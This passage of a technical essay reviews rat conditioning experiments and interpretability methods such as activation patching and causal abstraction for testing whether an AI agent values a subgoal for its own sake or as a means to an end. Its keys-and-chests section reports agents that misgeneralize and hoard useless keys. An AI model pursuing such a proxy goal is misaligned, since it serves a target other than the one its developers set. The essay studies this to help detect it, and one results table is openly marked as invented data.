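In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that one signal leads to food, then that a second signal leads to the first. Holland and Rescorla (1975) paired a tone with food, so that rats became more active when they heard it, and later devalued the food. Balleine and colleagues report that responses to second-order signals, which came before the tone but never before the food itself, are insensitive to this devaluation. The usual explanation is that the tone already had value when the rats met the new signal, so the signal could acquire its own value then, and the rats no longer needed to think of food when it appeared. The two training steps deliberately produce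 the same arrangement as in network B.

Sensory preconditioning swaps the first two stages:

1. A→B. The rat hears one neutral sound followed by another, with no food.
2. B→food. The second sound now comes with food, and the first does not appear at all.
3. Test A. The rat hears the first sound alone, without food, and the experimenter measures how long it spends at the food port.

A has never come before food, and it came before B only when B had no value that A could acquire. If the rat goes to the food port on hearing A, the obvious explanation is that it combines two things it has learned, that A leads to B and that B leads to food. A second pair of sounds, C and D, serves as a control. The rat hears them together in the first stage as often as it hears A and B, but D never comes with food.

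Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, ran this design on 21 rats with electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. On average the rats responded more to A than to C, though only 14 of the 21 did so individually. In recordings from the first stage, neurons that fired strongly for one sound in a pair tended to fire strongly for its partner, with correlations of about 0.75 within pairs and about 0.2 between sounds from different pairs. Some of this similarity could come from the two sounds being close together in time, but by the second day it extended across trials, which proximity does not easily explain. The rats had not yet received food with any of these sounds, so something like a link was present in the brain before there was an end for it to lead to.

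Recordings cannot show that the rats used this information. Jones, Esber and colleagues had already tested whether they did in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (2012), by inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex during the final test. The rats lost their extra response to A but responded normally to B. Jones and colleagues concluded that the region is needed when an animal has to infer a value, but not when it can rely on a value stored from experience. The normal response to B shows only that some other part of the brain could support it, not that B's value was stored.

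*Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports a similar division in people. Magnetic stimulation aimed at the orbitofrontal network impaired behaviour when participants had to mentally simulate an outcome, but not when they could rely on direct experience. Yet neurons in this region carry value signals in both situations. One suggested explanation is that the region always computes an inferred value, which is redundant when another region holds a stored value. If so, finding a computed value inside a system does not show that its behaviour depends on the computation.

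In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) moved the interference to the first stage, when the rats were learning that A leads to B. In 21 rats, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carried a protein that silences them when exposed to light. The 22 control rats received the same virus and light, but without the silencing protein. Both groups then learned equally well that B came with food.

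In the final test, the controls spent more time at the food port for A than for C, and the inhibited rats did not. If the inhibition had made no difference, the gap between A and C would still differ this much between the groups about one time in 25 (p = 0.04 for the interaction between cue and group). This is fairly weak evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier experiments well.

The inhibited rats did not visit the port less overall, but they responded about equally to A and C. They may never have learned which sound led to which. They may instead have treated A and C as the same sound. Hart and colleagues concede that this is hard to rule out formally, but think it is unlikely to be the main cause, because rats without a working orbitofrontal cortex can tell cues apart in other tasks. The researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex only during the sounds, so the experiment doesn't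 show whether it also has to be active just before or after them.

### Could the value have been stored after all?

Mediated learning is a rival explanation of sensory preconditioning in which the rats infer nothing at the test. When B plays in the second stage, it may remind the rat of A. The food would then arrive while the rat is thinking of A, so A would gain some value directly. At the test, the rat would retrieve a value it had stored days earlier.

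Hart and colleagues tested this by adding a devaluation stage. They divided 13 of the control rats into two groups. One group ate sugar pellets, received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and developed an aversion to the pellets. The other received the same injections a day apart from the pellets. The experimenters then played A six times without food. In the first two presentations, the rats with the aversion spent less time at the food port (p = 0.02), and after that both groups quickly stopped responding. Hart and colleagues argue that if A had acquired value directly, some response to it should have survived devaluation, and they saw no sign of one. They also cite earlier work in which sounds trained in this way did not acquire value of their own.

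The drop is good evidence that A's value depended on the pellets. But with only 13 rats and two informative presentations, a small stored component, like network C's 3, could easily go unnoticed. The devaluation test also used only A, with no second sound for comparison, and the rats had eaten the devalued pellets in the same chamber. Some of the drop may therefore have been a general reluctance to put their noses in the food port. The version with two levers avoids this problem.

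Devaluation also cannot detect one form of mediated learning. While the rat was thinking of A, it might have associated A with the food itself and not with a bare value. It would then think of pellets on hearing A, and an aversion to pellets would reduce its response. This value would still be instrumental under the criterion, since it would depend on a representation of the food. But A would be linked to the food directly instead of through B.

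A link test can separate these possibilities. Hart and colleagues mention a study of fear by Rizley and Rescorla (1972), in which B signalled something frightening instead of food. After training, the experimenters repeatedly presented B with nothing following it, and the response to A weakened too. A direct association from A to the frightening event should have survived, unless hearing B alone also reminded the animals of A and weakened A's own association in the same indirect way. That possibility is difficult to exclude from behaviour alone.

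### Computed and learned values in the same task

Most of these experiments test one value at a time. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) used a task in which, on their account, a rat computes one set of values from another set that it learns. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One opens the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and the other does the reverse. The rat must then go to the outcome port that opened. One outcome port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable intervals. The probabilities linking choice ports to outcome ports stay the same throughout a rat's training.

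In the model that Miller and colleagues fitted to the rats' behaviour, the rat keeps a running estimate V(o) of how well each outcome port pays, which it adjusts after every trial. It works out the value of a choice port c from these estimates and the probabilities of reaching each outcome port:

Q(c) = Σ P(o | c) × V(o)

Suppose the rat values the left outcome port at 0.8 and the right one at 0.2. The choice port that usually leads left is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

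Trials with an unusual connection distinguish planning from simply repeating rewarded choices. Suppose a rat chooses the port that normally leads to the left outcome port, but by chance ends up at the right one and finds water there. A planner then values the right outcome port more highly and becomes more likely to switch to the other choice, which usually leads there. A rat that merely repeats rewarded choices would stick with its original choice. All the rats showed the planner's pattern, and adding model-free learning to the model did not improve its fit. Fitting the behaviour did require a separate tendency to repeat past choices whether or not they had been rewarded.

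On this account, the value of a choice port is instrumental. The value of an outcome port is a stored average of past rewards, and the model has no separate term for what water is worth to the rat. If the model describes the rats correctly, satisfying their thirst should leave V(o) unchanged until they try the ports again. Miller and colleagues did not need to test this for their purpose, but doing so would show whether the outcome ports have terminal value under the criterion.

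Miller and colleagues wanted to find out what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes. Its neurons tracked the values of the outcome ports and only weakly those of the choice ports. Silencing the region changed the rats' behaviour, and the model reproduced this change only when the researchers disrupted the role of expected value in learning, not its role in choice. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that rats need the region at the moment of the test. Miller and colleagues point out that experimenters do not fully control when an animal learns and when it chooses. A rat facing a choice may go back over old information, which is more like learning. That would reconcile the two results, but it would also make the region's involvement a less reliable sign of planning than the earlier experiments suggested.

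### Keys and chests

An early experiment on artificial agents, now mainly of historical interest, came close to a link test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to navigate mazes containing keys and chests. The network received a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse ratio.

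In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier target because they appeared more often than rewards. They also say that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments, and that it is enough for their purposes that a plausible one exists.

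The alternative explanations matter more for the criterion. A chest was worth as much in the test as in training, so the experiment did not devalue the end, but the surplus keys had nothing to open. A network with a stored value for keys would collect them anyway. So would a planner that had learned that every key opens a chest, which was true in all the training mazes because chests never ran out. Such a planner would compute the value of a surplus key from the chests, using a false link, and the value would still be instrumental. Even the attempts to reach the pictures are consistent with a planner that mistook the pictures for keys. The detours also had little effect on the value of a chest, since a delay of 50 steps reduces it by only about 5 per cent with the discount factor of 0.999 used in training.

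Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) returned to the task in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using new mazes. Most had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying proportion had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, the agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had surplus keys. In a different task, where a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, it was enough for the cheese and dish to be apart in about 1 per cent of the training mazes.

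A theorem in the same paper explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training mazes distinguishes the wrong goal from the right one, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. When α is 0.001, training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score may produce such an agent. By the same reasoning, training might still produce network B if it included a few visibly worthless gems, even though B would score slightly worse than network A.

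As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training mazes, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In keys and chests, this worked well when the adversary was given that score. When it had to estimate the score from the agent's best past result, training with the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects too many keys rarely does well by luck where chests are scarce, so its best past result there is low and its shortfall looks small. Even an agent that passes the test may only have learned to leave keys alone once it is carrying a few, without computing anything about chests.

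A proper devaluation test on the original agent would have required worthless chests. A rat can taste that something has gone wrong with its food, but a simple network that has only seen valuable chests cannot recognise a worthless one. Similarly, a well-fed rat that has never eaten pellets on a full stomach cannot know that they are worth less when it is full. Including worthless chests in training would solve this, but it creates another problem, which the stored strategies below illustrate.

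### When the subgoal looks like the end

If researchers don't change the end, an agent's behaviour can be evidence for the wrong goal, as a theorem shows. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent's choices look like the pursuit of something. The measure is how much better researchers can predict the choices by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. If researchers don't know the utility function, they can take the highest score over all utility functions of some variable, such as whether the mouse gets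 the cheese.

Let D be the agent's decisions, T a further outcome and S something that lies between them. The theorem on what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals states that

if D ⊥ T | S, then MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

The measure, MEG, stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The condition on the left means that once we know S, we learn nothing more about T from the agent's decisions. In that case, the agent looks at least as strongly directed towards S as towards T.

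In the maze, let S be whether the agent has the key and T whether it gets the gem. Suppose the key is the only way to the gem and leads to it 90 per cent of the time. The best account of the agent's behaviour in terms of the gem might give a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it. An equivalent account in terms of the key gives a utility of 0.9 for having the key and 0 for not having it. Every action has the same expected utility in both accounts, so they predict the same choices. Any account in terms of the gem can be translated this way, so the best account in terms of the key predicts behaviour at least as well. It predicts behaviour better if S also includes the key's colour and the agent prefers red keys to blue ones that open the same door, because only an account in terms of keys can include that preference.

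MacDermott and colleagues explain the result by noting that a rational agent in this position wants the key in all circumstances, so wanting it as a means is indistinguishable from wanting it for itself. They see this as an advantage, since an agent directed towards next week must also be directed towards tomorrow, and researchers can find evidence of a goal without looking arbitrarily far ahead. But it is a drawback for anyone trying to tell means from ends, because a behavioural measure of this kind can never rank the gem above a key that fully mediates access to it, even for network A.

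The theorem also implies that an experimenter has to break its condition, for example by varying the gem's worth where the agent can see it. Let T now be the worth of what the agent ends up with. Suppose the agent takes the key when the gem is valuable and leaves it when the gem is worthless. The gem's visible worth then connects the agent's decisions to T by a route that bypasses the key, so the condition no longer holds. No fixed utility for having the key predicts both choices. Devaluation creates such a route, whereas longer recordings from an unchanging maze do not.

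MacDermott and colleagues also note that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations an agent meets, so two nearly identical agents can receive very different scores if an early choice takes them to different places. They suggest that examining an agent's mechanisms could have advantages here, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

### Stored strategies that look like planning

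Varying the gem's worth in training could teach the network to plan, but the network could instead store two values for the key, 7.29 when a valuable gem is in view and 0 when a worthless one is. It would then pass a devaluation test that used the same two kinds of gem. This network works like the lamp-driven network in the previous section, but it responds to the gem's appearance instead of the lamp.

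Akam and colleagues showed by simulation how easily this can happen in a task like Miller and colleagues'. Their simplified version also has two choices, A and B, which usually lead to states a and b, and rewards that alternate between being likely in a and likely in b. One simulated agent uses the last reward as a cue, storing separate values for choosing A and choosing B for each combination of the state it reached and whether it was rewarded, eight in all. It learns, for instance, to choose A after a reward in a. It makes this choice without using any information about what A leads to. Another agent estimates which state is currently more likely to give a reward and has a stored response for each.

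Both agents behaved enough like planners that standard analyses would classify them as planning. They also received more reward than a simple model-free agent, so training would favour them. In the simplified task, the simple agent was rewarded on 59.4 per cent of trials and a planner on 64.9 per cent, which leaves ample room for a clever stored strategy to improve on the simple agent. In the original task, which researchers had used mainly with people, the simple agent and the planner were both rewarded on about 56 per cent of trials, so neither planning nor imitating it brought any gain.

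The agent that estimates which state gives more reward is a useful test of the four conditions. It meets the end condition because it has an internal quantity that encodes each state's value, and changing that quantity changes its choice. It fails the link condition because, if A began to lead to b, it would keep choosing A whenever a was giving high reward, until it learned otherwise from new rewards.

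This matters for the rats that Miller and colleagues studied, because their task has the same structure as the simplified version, including the probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the connection between choices and outcomes never changed for any rat. Their finding that model-free learning added nothing to the model counts against the simpler stored strategies. It is weaker evidence against an agent that tracks which outcome port is currently giving rewards and has a fixed response to each. Reversing the connections would help to distinguish this strategy from planning, provided that the rats could learn about the reversal without earning rewards from it. But reversing them every day would let the rats learn another stored rule for reversals.

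Each test therefore works best the first time. Devaluation was convincing in Adams and Dickinson's rats partly because their lever training had not prepared them for the food to become repellent. An agent trained on a wide range of changes is much harder to surprise, and a language model is harder still, because its training text may well include stories about worthless treasure and changed locks.

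The more combinations a network handles correctly that were not in its training data, the less plausible it is that it relies on stored values. If the gem can have any of ten worths and the key any of ten chances of working, the network needs 100 stored values to match what a planner gets from one multiplication, and it must have been trained on all 100 combinations or filled in the gaps in some other way. But for any finite set of tests, some table of stored values passes all of them, and a large network can store a large table.

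## Finding the represented end and changing it

A behavioural test changes the gem and relies on the agent to update its representation of the gem's value. In an artificial network, researchers can change the representation directly and leave the gem as it is. A table of responses indexed by the gem's appearance passes many behavioural tests, but it gives the same response as before if the gem looks the same.

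The internal test combines methods from several papers:

1. Choose a task in which the end's worth, the link and the subgoal vary independently.
2. Find activity that may carry the end and the link, and check that it holds more than a copy of the input.
3. Choose a readout to serve as the value signal.
4. Replace the end representation, then the link, without touching the input.
5. Block the path from the end representation to the value signal, then restore it.
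6. Compare the results with control patches and with what a planner would do.
7. Run the same steps on a system that computes its subgoals from its goal by design.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a shorter procedure on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes for information a planner would need, watched the decoded plan develop as the agent computed, and then altered the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They wanted to know whether the agent plans at all, so they did not need to vary the end's value.

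### A task that separates the end from the subgoal

Suppose the key never fits when the gem is worthless. Activity copied from such a maze could then lower the key's value either because the gem is worthless or because the key doesn't fit. To separate these explanations, researchers need mazes that vary each factor independently. Four gem worths (0, 5, 10 and 20), a key that fits or doesn't, and either a key or a useless pebble in the corner give 16 kinds of maze, which lets researchers compare runs that differ in only one respect.

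If the agent never met a worthless gem in training, its activations may have no state that represents one, so there may be nothing to copy. The best substitute is then the state for the lowest worth it did meet, although the computed share will no longer have its simple meaning.

Finally, the maze must allow the agent to choose differently. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, so that an altered plan would show up in the agent's behavior. They designed 25 levels of each type and reflected and rotated each level to make eight versions, giving 200 levels of each type.

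### Candidates for the end and the link

Training a probe is the easiest way to find candidate representations of the end, but the probe may compute the answer itself from information about the input. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes, some of which received the activations for only one square of the board, and by training baseline probes on the raw observation. If a probe does much better on the activations than on the raw observation, the network has probably computed something that is hard to read off the board.

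Comparison with a baseline probe on the raw picture works well for the link, because whether a key fits depends on its shape and the lock's, which a small probe cannot easily compare from the picture. It works badly for the end if the gem's colour shows its worth, because the baseline probe can read the colour too. One solution is to show the worth by colour in some mazes and by a number on a sign in others. A probe trained on the coloured gems and tested on the signs can succeed only if the network represents worth in a common form.

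Even then, the probe has only nominated a candidate for the interventions to test.

### What to measure

The key's value could show up in at least three places: a value output, the agent's preference among actions, or an internal plan.

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have a value output, which estimates future reward. The estimate is in units of reward, so researchers can compare it directly with the planner's 7.29. But in many agents the value output only helps with training, and a separate output chooses the actions, so the value output could fall to 0 while the agent still picked up the key.

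In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in agents with two levels. The upper level chooses a subgoal and passes a compressed description of it to the lower level, which moves the agent. Developers commonly train this description to predict value. For an agent at position 5 on a number line, goals at 4 and 6 have the same value because both are one step away. The description "one step away" is therefore enough to estimate the value, but not to choose which way to move.

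Hyeon and colleagues proved that a description can preserve everything needed for value and still lack what is needed for action. In a small grid world where they could calculate both kinds of information exactly, success depended much more on the information about actions. A description that kept the goal's direction but discarded its distance tended to succeed. When they replaced descriptions trained for value with ones trained for action in simulated robot tasks, success rose from 16 to 41 per cent in one comparison with three cubes, and from 5 to 53 per cent in a task where the agent saw only images.

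The goals in that study are states to reach, so the finding does not directly concern how much a goal is worth, but it suggests a problem that could arise in the maze. Suppose two gems are worth the same, but one is behind a red door and the other behind a blue one. Activity that predicts the value output may encode a gem's worth but not which gem it is. Patching that activity could change the value output correctly but reveal little about why the agent chose the red key.

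The action preference avoids this problem, and every agent has one. The best measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to go for the key than for the alternative. When the probability of going for the key falls only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. But a preference is relative, so a patch that made the alternative more attractive would look the same as one that made the key less attractive. The zero point also depends on the alternative.

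Reading an agent's internal plan can also show whether an intervention changed the plan itself. Bush and colleagues did this by decoding, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. In the maze, a new route that leaves out the key would be much better evidence than wandering after a clumsy patch. But a plan shows only whether the key is on the route, not how large the key's value is, and some agents may have no plan that a probe can read.

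One sensible approach is to measure the size of the effect with the value output or the log-odds, then check what the agent does. If the value output responds to the gem but the action preference doesn't, only the value output has passed the test.

### Replacing the end representation

The basic operation is activation patching, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) also calls an interchange intervention. The *base* run is the one researchers want to change, such as a run in a maze with a gem worth 10. The *source* run, in the same maze but with a worthless gem, supplies the new end representation.

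Patching in the gem's representation from a run where the gem is worthless should lower a planner's value for the key from 7.29 to 0, even though the screen still shows a valuable gem. Patching from a run with a gem worth 20 should double the key's value, and patching from a run with a valuable gem into a maze with a worthless one should restore it. If the agent sees the maze afresh at every step, researchers have to repeat the patch each time, or the network will recompute the gem's original worth from the screen.

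Setting the activity to zero without a source run is an *ablation*, which is a different test. Suppose the network stores the gem's worth as a difference from the usual 10, on a scale where 0 means a usual gem and −1 means a worthless one. Setting the activity to zero then makes it represent a gem worth 10. Network A would keep its value of 7.29 and look exactly like network B, which stores the number. *Causal Abstraction* makes the general point that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

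Researchers can edit the link in the same way, using a source run in which the lock has changed. As in the behavioural version, changing another door's lock serves as a control. Researchers can also patch the end from one source run and the link from another to check that the gem's worth makes no difference once the link is broken.

### Blocking the path and restoring it

Researchers can test the path condition with the red lamp that signals a worthless gem. Suppose that turning the lamp on lowers the key's value from 7.29 to 0. Researchers turn it on again but hold the end representation where it was with the lamp off. If the key's value falls only to 2.29, 5 of the 7.29 drop came by some other route. They also leave the lamp off and patch in the end representation from a run with the lamp on. If the value falls to 5, the end representation accounts for the other 2.29.

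Geiger and colleagues define these quantities as direct and indirect effects. They add up to the total here because the two routes contribute separately, but they don't always do so. If either route alone were enough to bring the key's value to 0, each effect would be 7.29, and their sum would be twice the total. Both tests are therefore worth running.

A more precise version, *path patching*, acts on the connection between two components. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes the method as freezing the other activations so that only the effect of one component on another remains. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops it as a general way to state and test claims about where in a network a behaviour comes from. In the maze, the sender is the end representation and the receiver is whatever computes the key's value:

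- **Blocking:** the network receives the news that the gem is worthless, but the receiver still gets the old end representation. If this path carries the whole effect, the key's value stays at 7.29.
- **Restoring:** everything else keeps its old activity, and only the receiver gets the new end representation. The key's value should fall to 0.

Freezing too much of the network's activity can hide a real plan. A planner may work backwards from the gem to the open door and from the door to the key. If researchers change the representation of the gem but freeze the activity that represents the door's value, the change can't affect the key's value, and the planner appears to ignore its end. They have to leave the intermediate steps of the hypothesised plan free to change.

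### When a network implements a computation

*Causal abstraction* is a standard for deciding whether the results of these tests justify saying that the network computes 0.729·g·p, where g is the gem's worth and p is the chance that the key works. Researchers write the hypothesised computation as a small causal model, with variables for g, p and the key's value. They then propose an *alignment*, which assigns a part of the network to each variable and gives a rule τ for translating that part's activity into the variable's value.

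The small model is an abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. For every input x and every intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(N_i(x)) = P_τ(i)(τ(x))

N_i is the network after the intervention, and P_τ(i) is the planner after the corresponding one. In practice, researchers swap the network's end representation and observe its behavior, then make the corresponding change to g in the formula and calculate the predicted behavior. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the observed and predicted behavior match. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models.

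Testing every intervention is feasible only for tiny tasks, so researchers test a sample for larger ones. In an example from *Causal Abstraction*, a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to output whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two.

A model's accuracy means little without rival models to compare it with. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the same kind of matching task and tested three small models of the network, all of which solve the task perfectly. A model that computes whether each pair matches reached 100 per cent accuracy in the network's first layer. One that computes this only for the left pair reached 99 per cent,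 and one that only stores the first object stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance.

In the maze, the obvious rivals are the formulas for networks A, B, C and D. Swapping the gem's worth separates A from B and C. Only swapping the link separates A from D, because D also uses the gem's worth, multiplying it by a stored forecast. The comparison also needs a finer measure than whether the agent takes the key, since A and C will often make the same choice. *Causal Abstraction* allows other measures of agreement, such as the average gap between the network's value and the formula's.

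The standard depends heavily on which translations researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can map any network onto any algorithm. In their experiments on a task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence, flexible translations reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but assumes that the network stores information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't always do so. Researchers should therefore fix the type of translation before they see the results. If a linear translation finds no representation of the end, they should report only that the test found none, since the network may have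 one in another form.

### Searching for a subspace

A network seldom stores a variable in a single neuron, so the alignment may assign g one or more directions that span many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how easy it is to miss such a direction. Their example network has two hidden neurons and outputs yes only if both of its inputs are 1. The first input can represent whether the gem is valuable, the second whether the key fits, and the output whether to take the key. The network adds the values of its two hidden neurons and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.8.

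| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Takes the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: worthless gem, key fits | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| Source: valuable gem, key fits | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | No |
| Base with the gem's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |

The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of gem and key. Swapping neuron 1 alone therefore fails, and so does swapping neuron 2 alone, which gives the same base a sum of 0.94. A researcher who tried only these two swaps would wrongly conclude that neither neuron represents the gem. If researchers rotate the activity back, swap the gem coordinate and then undo their rotation, the network takes the key, as the formula predicts.

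*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers take many pairs of base and source runs and use the small causal model to calculate the correct answer after each swap. They freeze the network's weights and adjust only the rotation, using gradient descent, until the swaps produce those answers as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

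In the original version, researchers choose the number of directions by hand, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) also avoid preparing a correct answer for every pair. They specify how a swap should change the answer and read the expected answers from the frozen network. On a standard benchmark, this did about as well as the supervised method with the same amount of data.

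If researchers search for directions that lower the key's value when changed, and then report that changing them lowers it, they have only repeated the search. A better design is to search in mazes where the gem lies in the open and no key is involved, using the agent's readiness to go for the gem as the target to match. Researchers can then change the same directions in mazes with a locked door. If the network computes the key's value from the gem's worth, and represents the gem the same way in both kinds of maze, the key's value should change too.

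Geiger and colleagues also checked what a subspace contains. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The search found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a record of whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that recorded which words were present, so the network had stored the words' identities rather than the relation between them. In the matching task, by contrast, the record of whether two objects were equal did not split into records of which objects they were.

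The same check applies to the gem. If the supposed representation of its worth splits into its colour and the number on its sign, a patch may only change which gem the network detects. A network that looks up stored values for differently coloured gems would respond to that patch in the same way as one that plans.

The search failed on small random networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it found directions that changed the output as required. A large layer contains many directions that do this by chance, so researchers should run the same search on an untrained copy of the agent and measure success only on levels that the search did not use.

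### An invented result over 200 levels

The numbers in this example are made up. Researchers test an agent on 200 levels, each with a gem worth 10 and a key that fits. They have already found the representation of the end in other levels and have checked that the value signal is about 0 for a pebble.

| Condition (invented data) | Mean value of the key | Network A would give |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 7.3 | 7.29 |
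| End patched to worthless | 1.1 | 0 |
| Random patch of equal size | 6.9 | 7.29 |
| Link patched to broken | 1.9 | 0 |

The raw computed share is

(7.3 − 1.1) / 7.3 = 6.2 / 7.3 ≈ 0.85

Some of the drop may come from disturbing the network at all. The random patch estimates how much, because it changes the activations by the same amount in a direction unrelated to the gem. Bush and colleagues used a similar control, with random vectors scaled to match the length of the real ones. Here the disturbance costs 0.4, and subtracting it gives

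(6.9 − 1.1) / 7.3 = 5.8 / 7.3 ≈ 0.79

Dividing by 7.3 keeps the share relative to the key's normal value. The subtraction assumes the end patch causes as much general disturbance as the random patch. If the end patch causes less, the share lies between 0.79 and 0.85.

The key's value is mostly instrumental, with roughly four-fifths of it computed from the gem. The agent meets the end and link conditions for most of the value and comes close to the size that planning predicts. The end patch did not change the input, which is also evidence for the path condition, although blocking and restoring would show whether the effect reaches the key's value by the expected route. The rest of the value may be stored or come from another end that the researchers did not change.

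The link result allows a rough breakdown of the original 7.3. If both patches worked completely, 1.1 does not depend on the gem, 0.8 depends on the gem but not on the lock (as all of network D's value does), and 5.4, or 74 per cent, depends on both. The 0.8 is the least certain figure, because a link patch that only partly worked could also have left it.

A very different agent could produce the same averages. If the agent computed the whole value on 170 levels and read out a stored 7.3 on the other 30, the mean after the end patch would still be about 1.1 and the share 0.85. Researchers should therefore check the results level by level before describing the agent as a mixture like network C.

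The 200 levels may also behave more like 25 independent observations if they are eight versions each of 25 designs, as Bush and colleagues' levels were. With a standard deviation of 2 between levels, the standard error of the mean is 0.14 for 200 independent levels and 0.4 for 25, and 0.4 is as large as the whole effect of the random patch.

### A planner that should pass

A low computed share could mean that the agent stores the key's value, or that the researchers patched the wrong place. A *positive control*, a system designed to compute its subgoals from its goal, helps distinguish the two. If the test finds a low computed share in that system, the test has failed.

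Cheng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a suitable planner for simulated robots. It receives an image of the goal and compresses it into a list of numbers, z. A generator G then produces a subgoal s, which is a compressed picture of what the robot should see a few steps from now:

s = G(h, z, Δ, t)

Here h is the recent history, Δ is the number of steps left until the goal, and t is how far ahead the subgoal should lie. The planner generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and ranks those that end closest to s highest.

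The subgoal strongly affects what the planner does. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal 150 steps away, the full system succeeded 64.7 per cent of the time. When Cheng and colleagues still used the subgoal to propose actions but scored the outcomes against the final goal, the success rate fell to 6.7 per cent.

Researchers can patch in z from a run with a different goal image. The subgoal s should then change to the one G would produce for the new goal, and the ranking of action sequences should change accordingly. In SAGE, the part that proposes actions receives z directly as well as through s. Its proposals may therefore still change when researchers change z and hold s fixed, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole effect of z to the subgoal. The test requires distant goals, because SAGE skips the subgoal when the next sequence of actions can already reach the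 goal.

Researchers cannot use SAGE to check every step. Its goal is an image to match and has no separate worth, so they can swap one goal for another but cannot make the goal worthless. The information about what leads to what is mostly in the generator's weights, so there is no obvious link to patch. A small artificial network is more useful for these steps. Researchers can set its weights by hand, as *Causal Abstraction* does for the matching task, or train it with an objective that rewards agreement with a chosen causal model under interventions. They could build copies of networks A, B and C this way and check that the test returns shares of about 1, 0 and 0.59.

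Researchers know in advance where the goal enters in all these controls, but they won't know that for the agent they want to test. For a fair practice run, someone who hasn't seen the design therefore has to start by searching for where the goal enters.

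## How an intervention can mislead, and the checks for it

A patch can mislead by lowering the key's value in a network that never computes it from the gem, or by leaving the value unchanged in a network that does. A positive control like SAGE shows whether a test can detect a real dependence, but it doesn't show whether a strong effect in an unfamiliar agent reflects how that agent normally works.

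### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Consider a version of network B with three hidden units, adapted from a toy example that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Unit 1 holds the gem's worth, perhaps because the network needs it for something else, and has no influence on the key's value. Unit 2 is 0 in every maze. Unit 3 holds the stored 7.29. The network computes

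key's value = 1.458 × unit 2 + unit 3

which comes to 7.29 in every ordinary run. A researcher looking for the end representation might hit on the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the base run's activity to

patched = base + (p_source − p_base) × v

where p is how far a run's activity extends along v.

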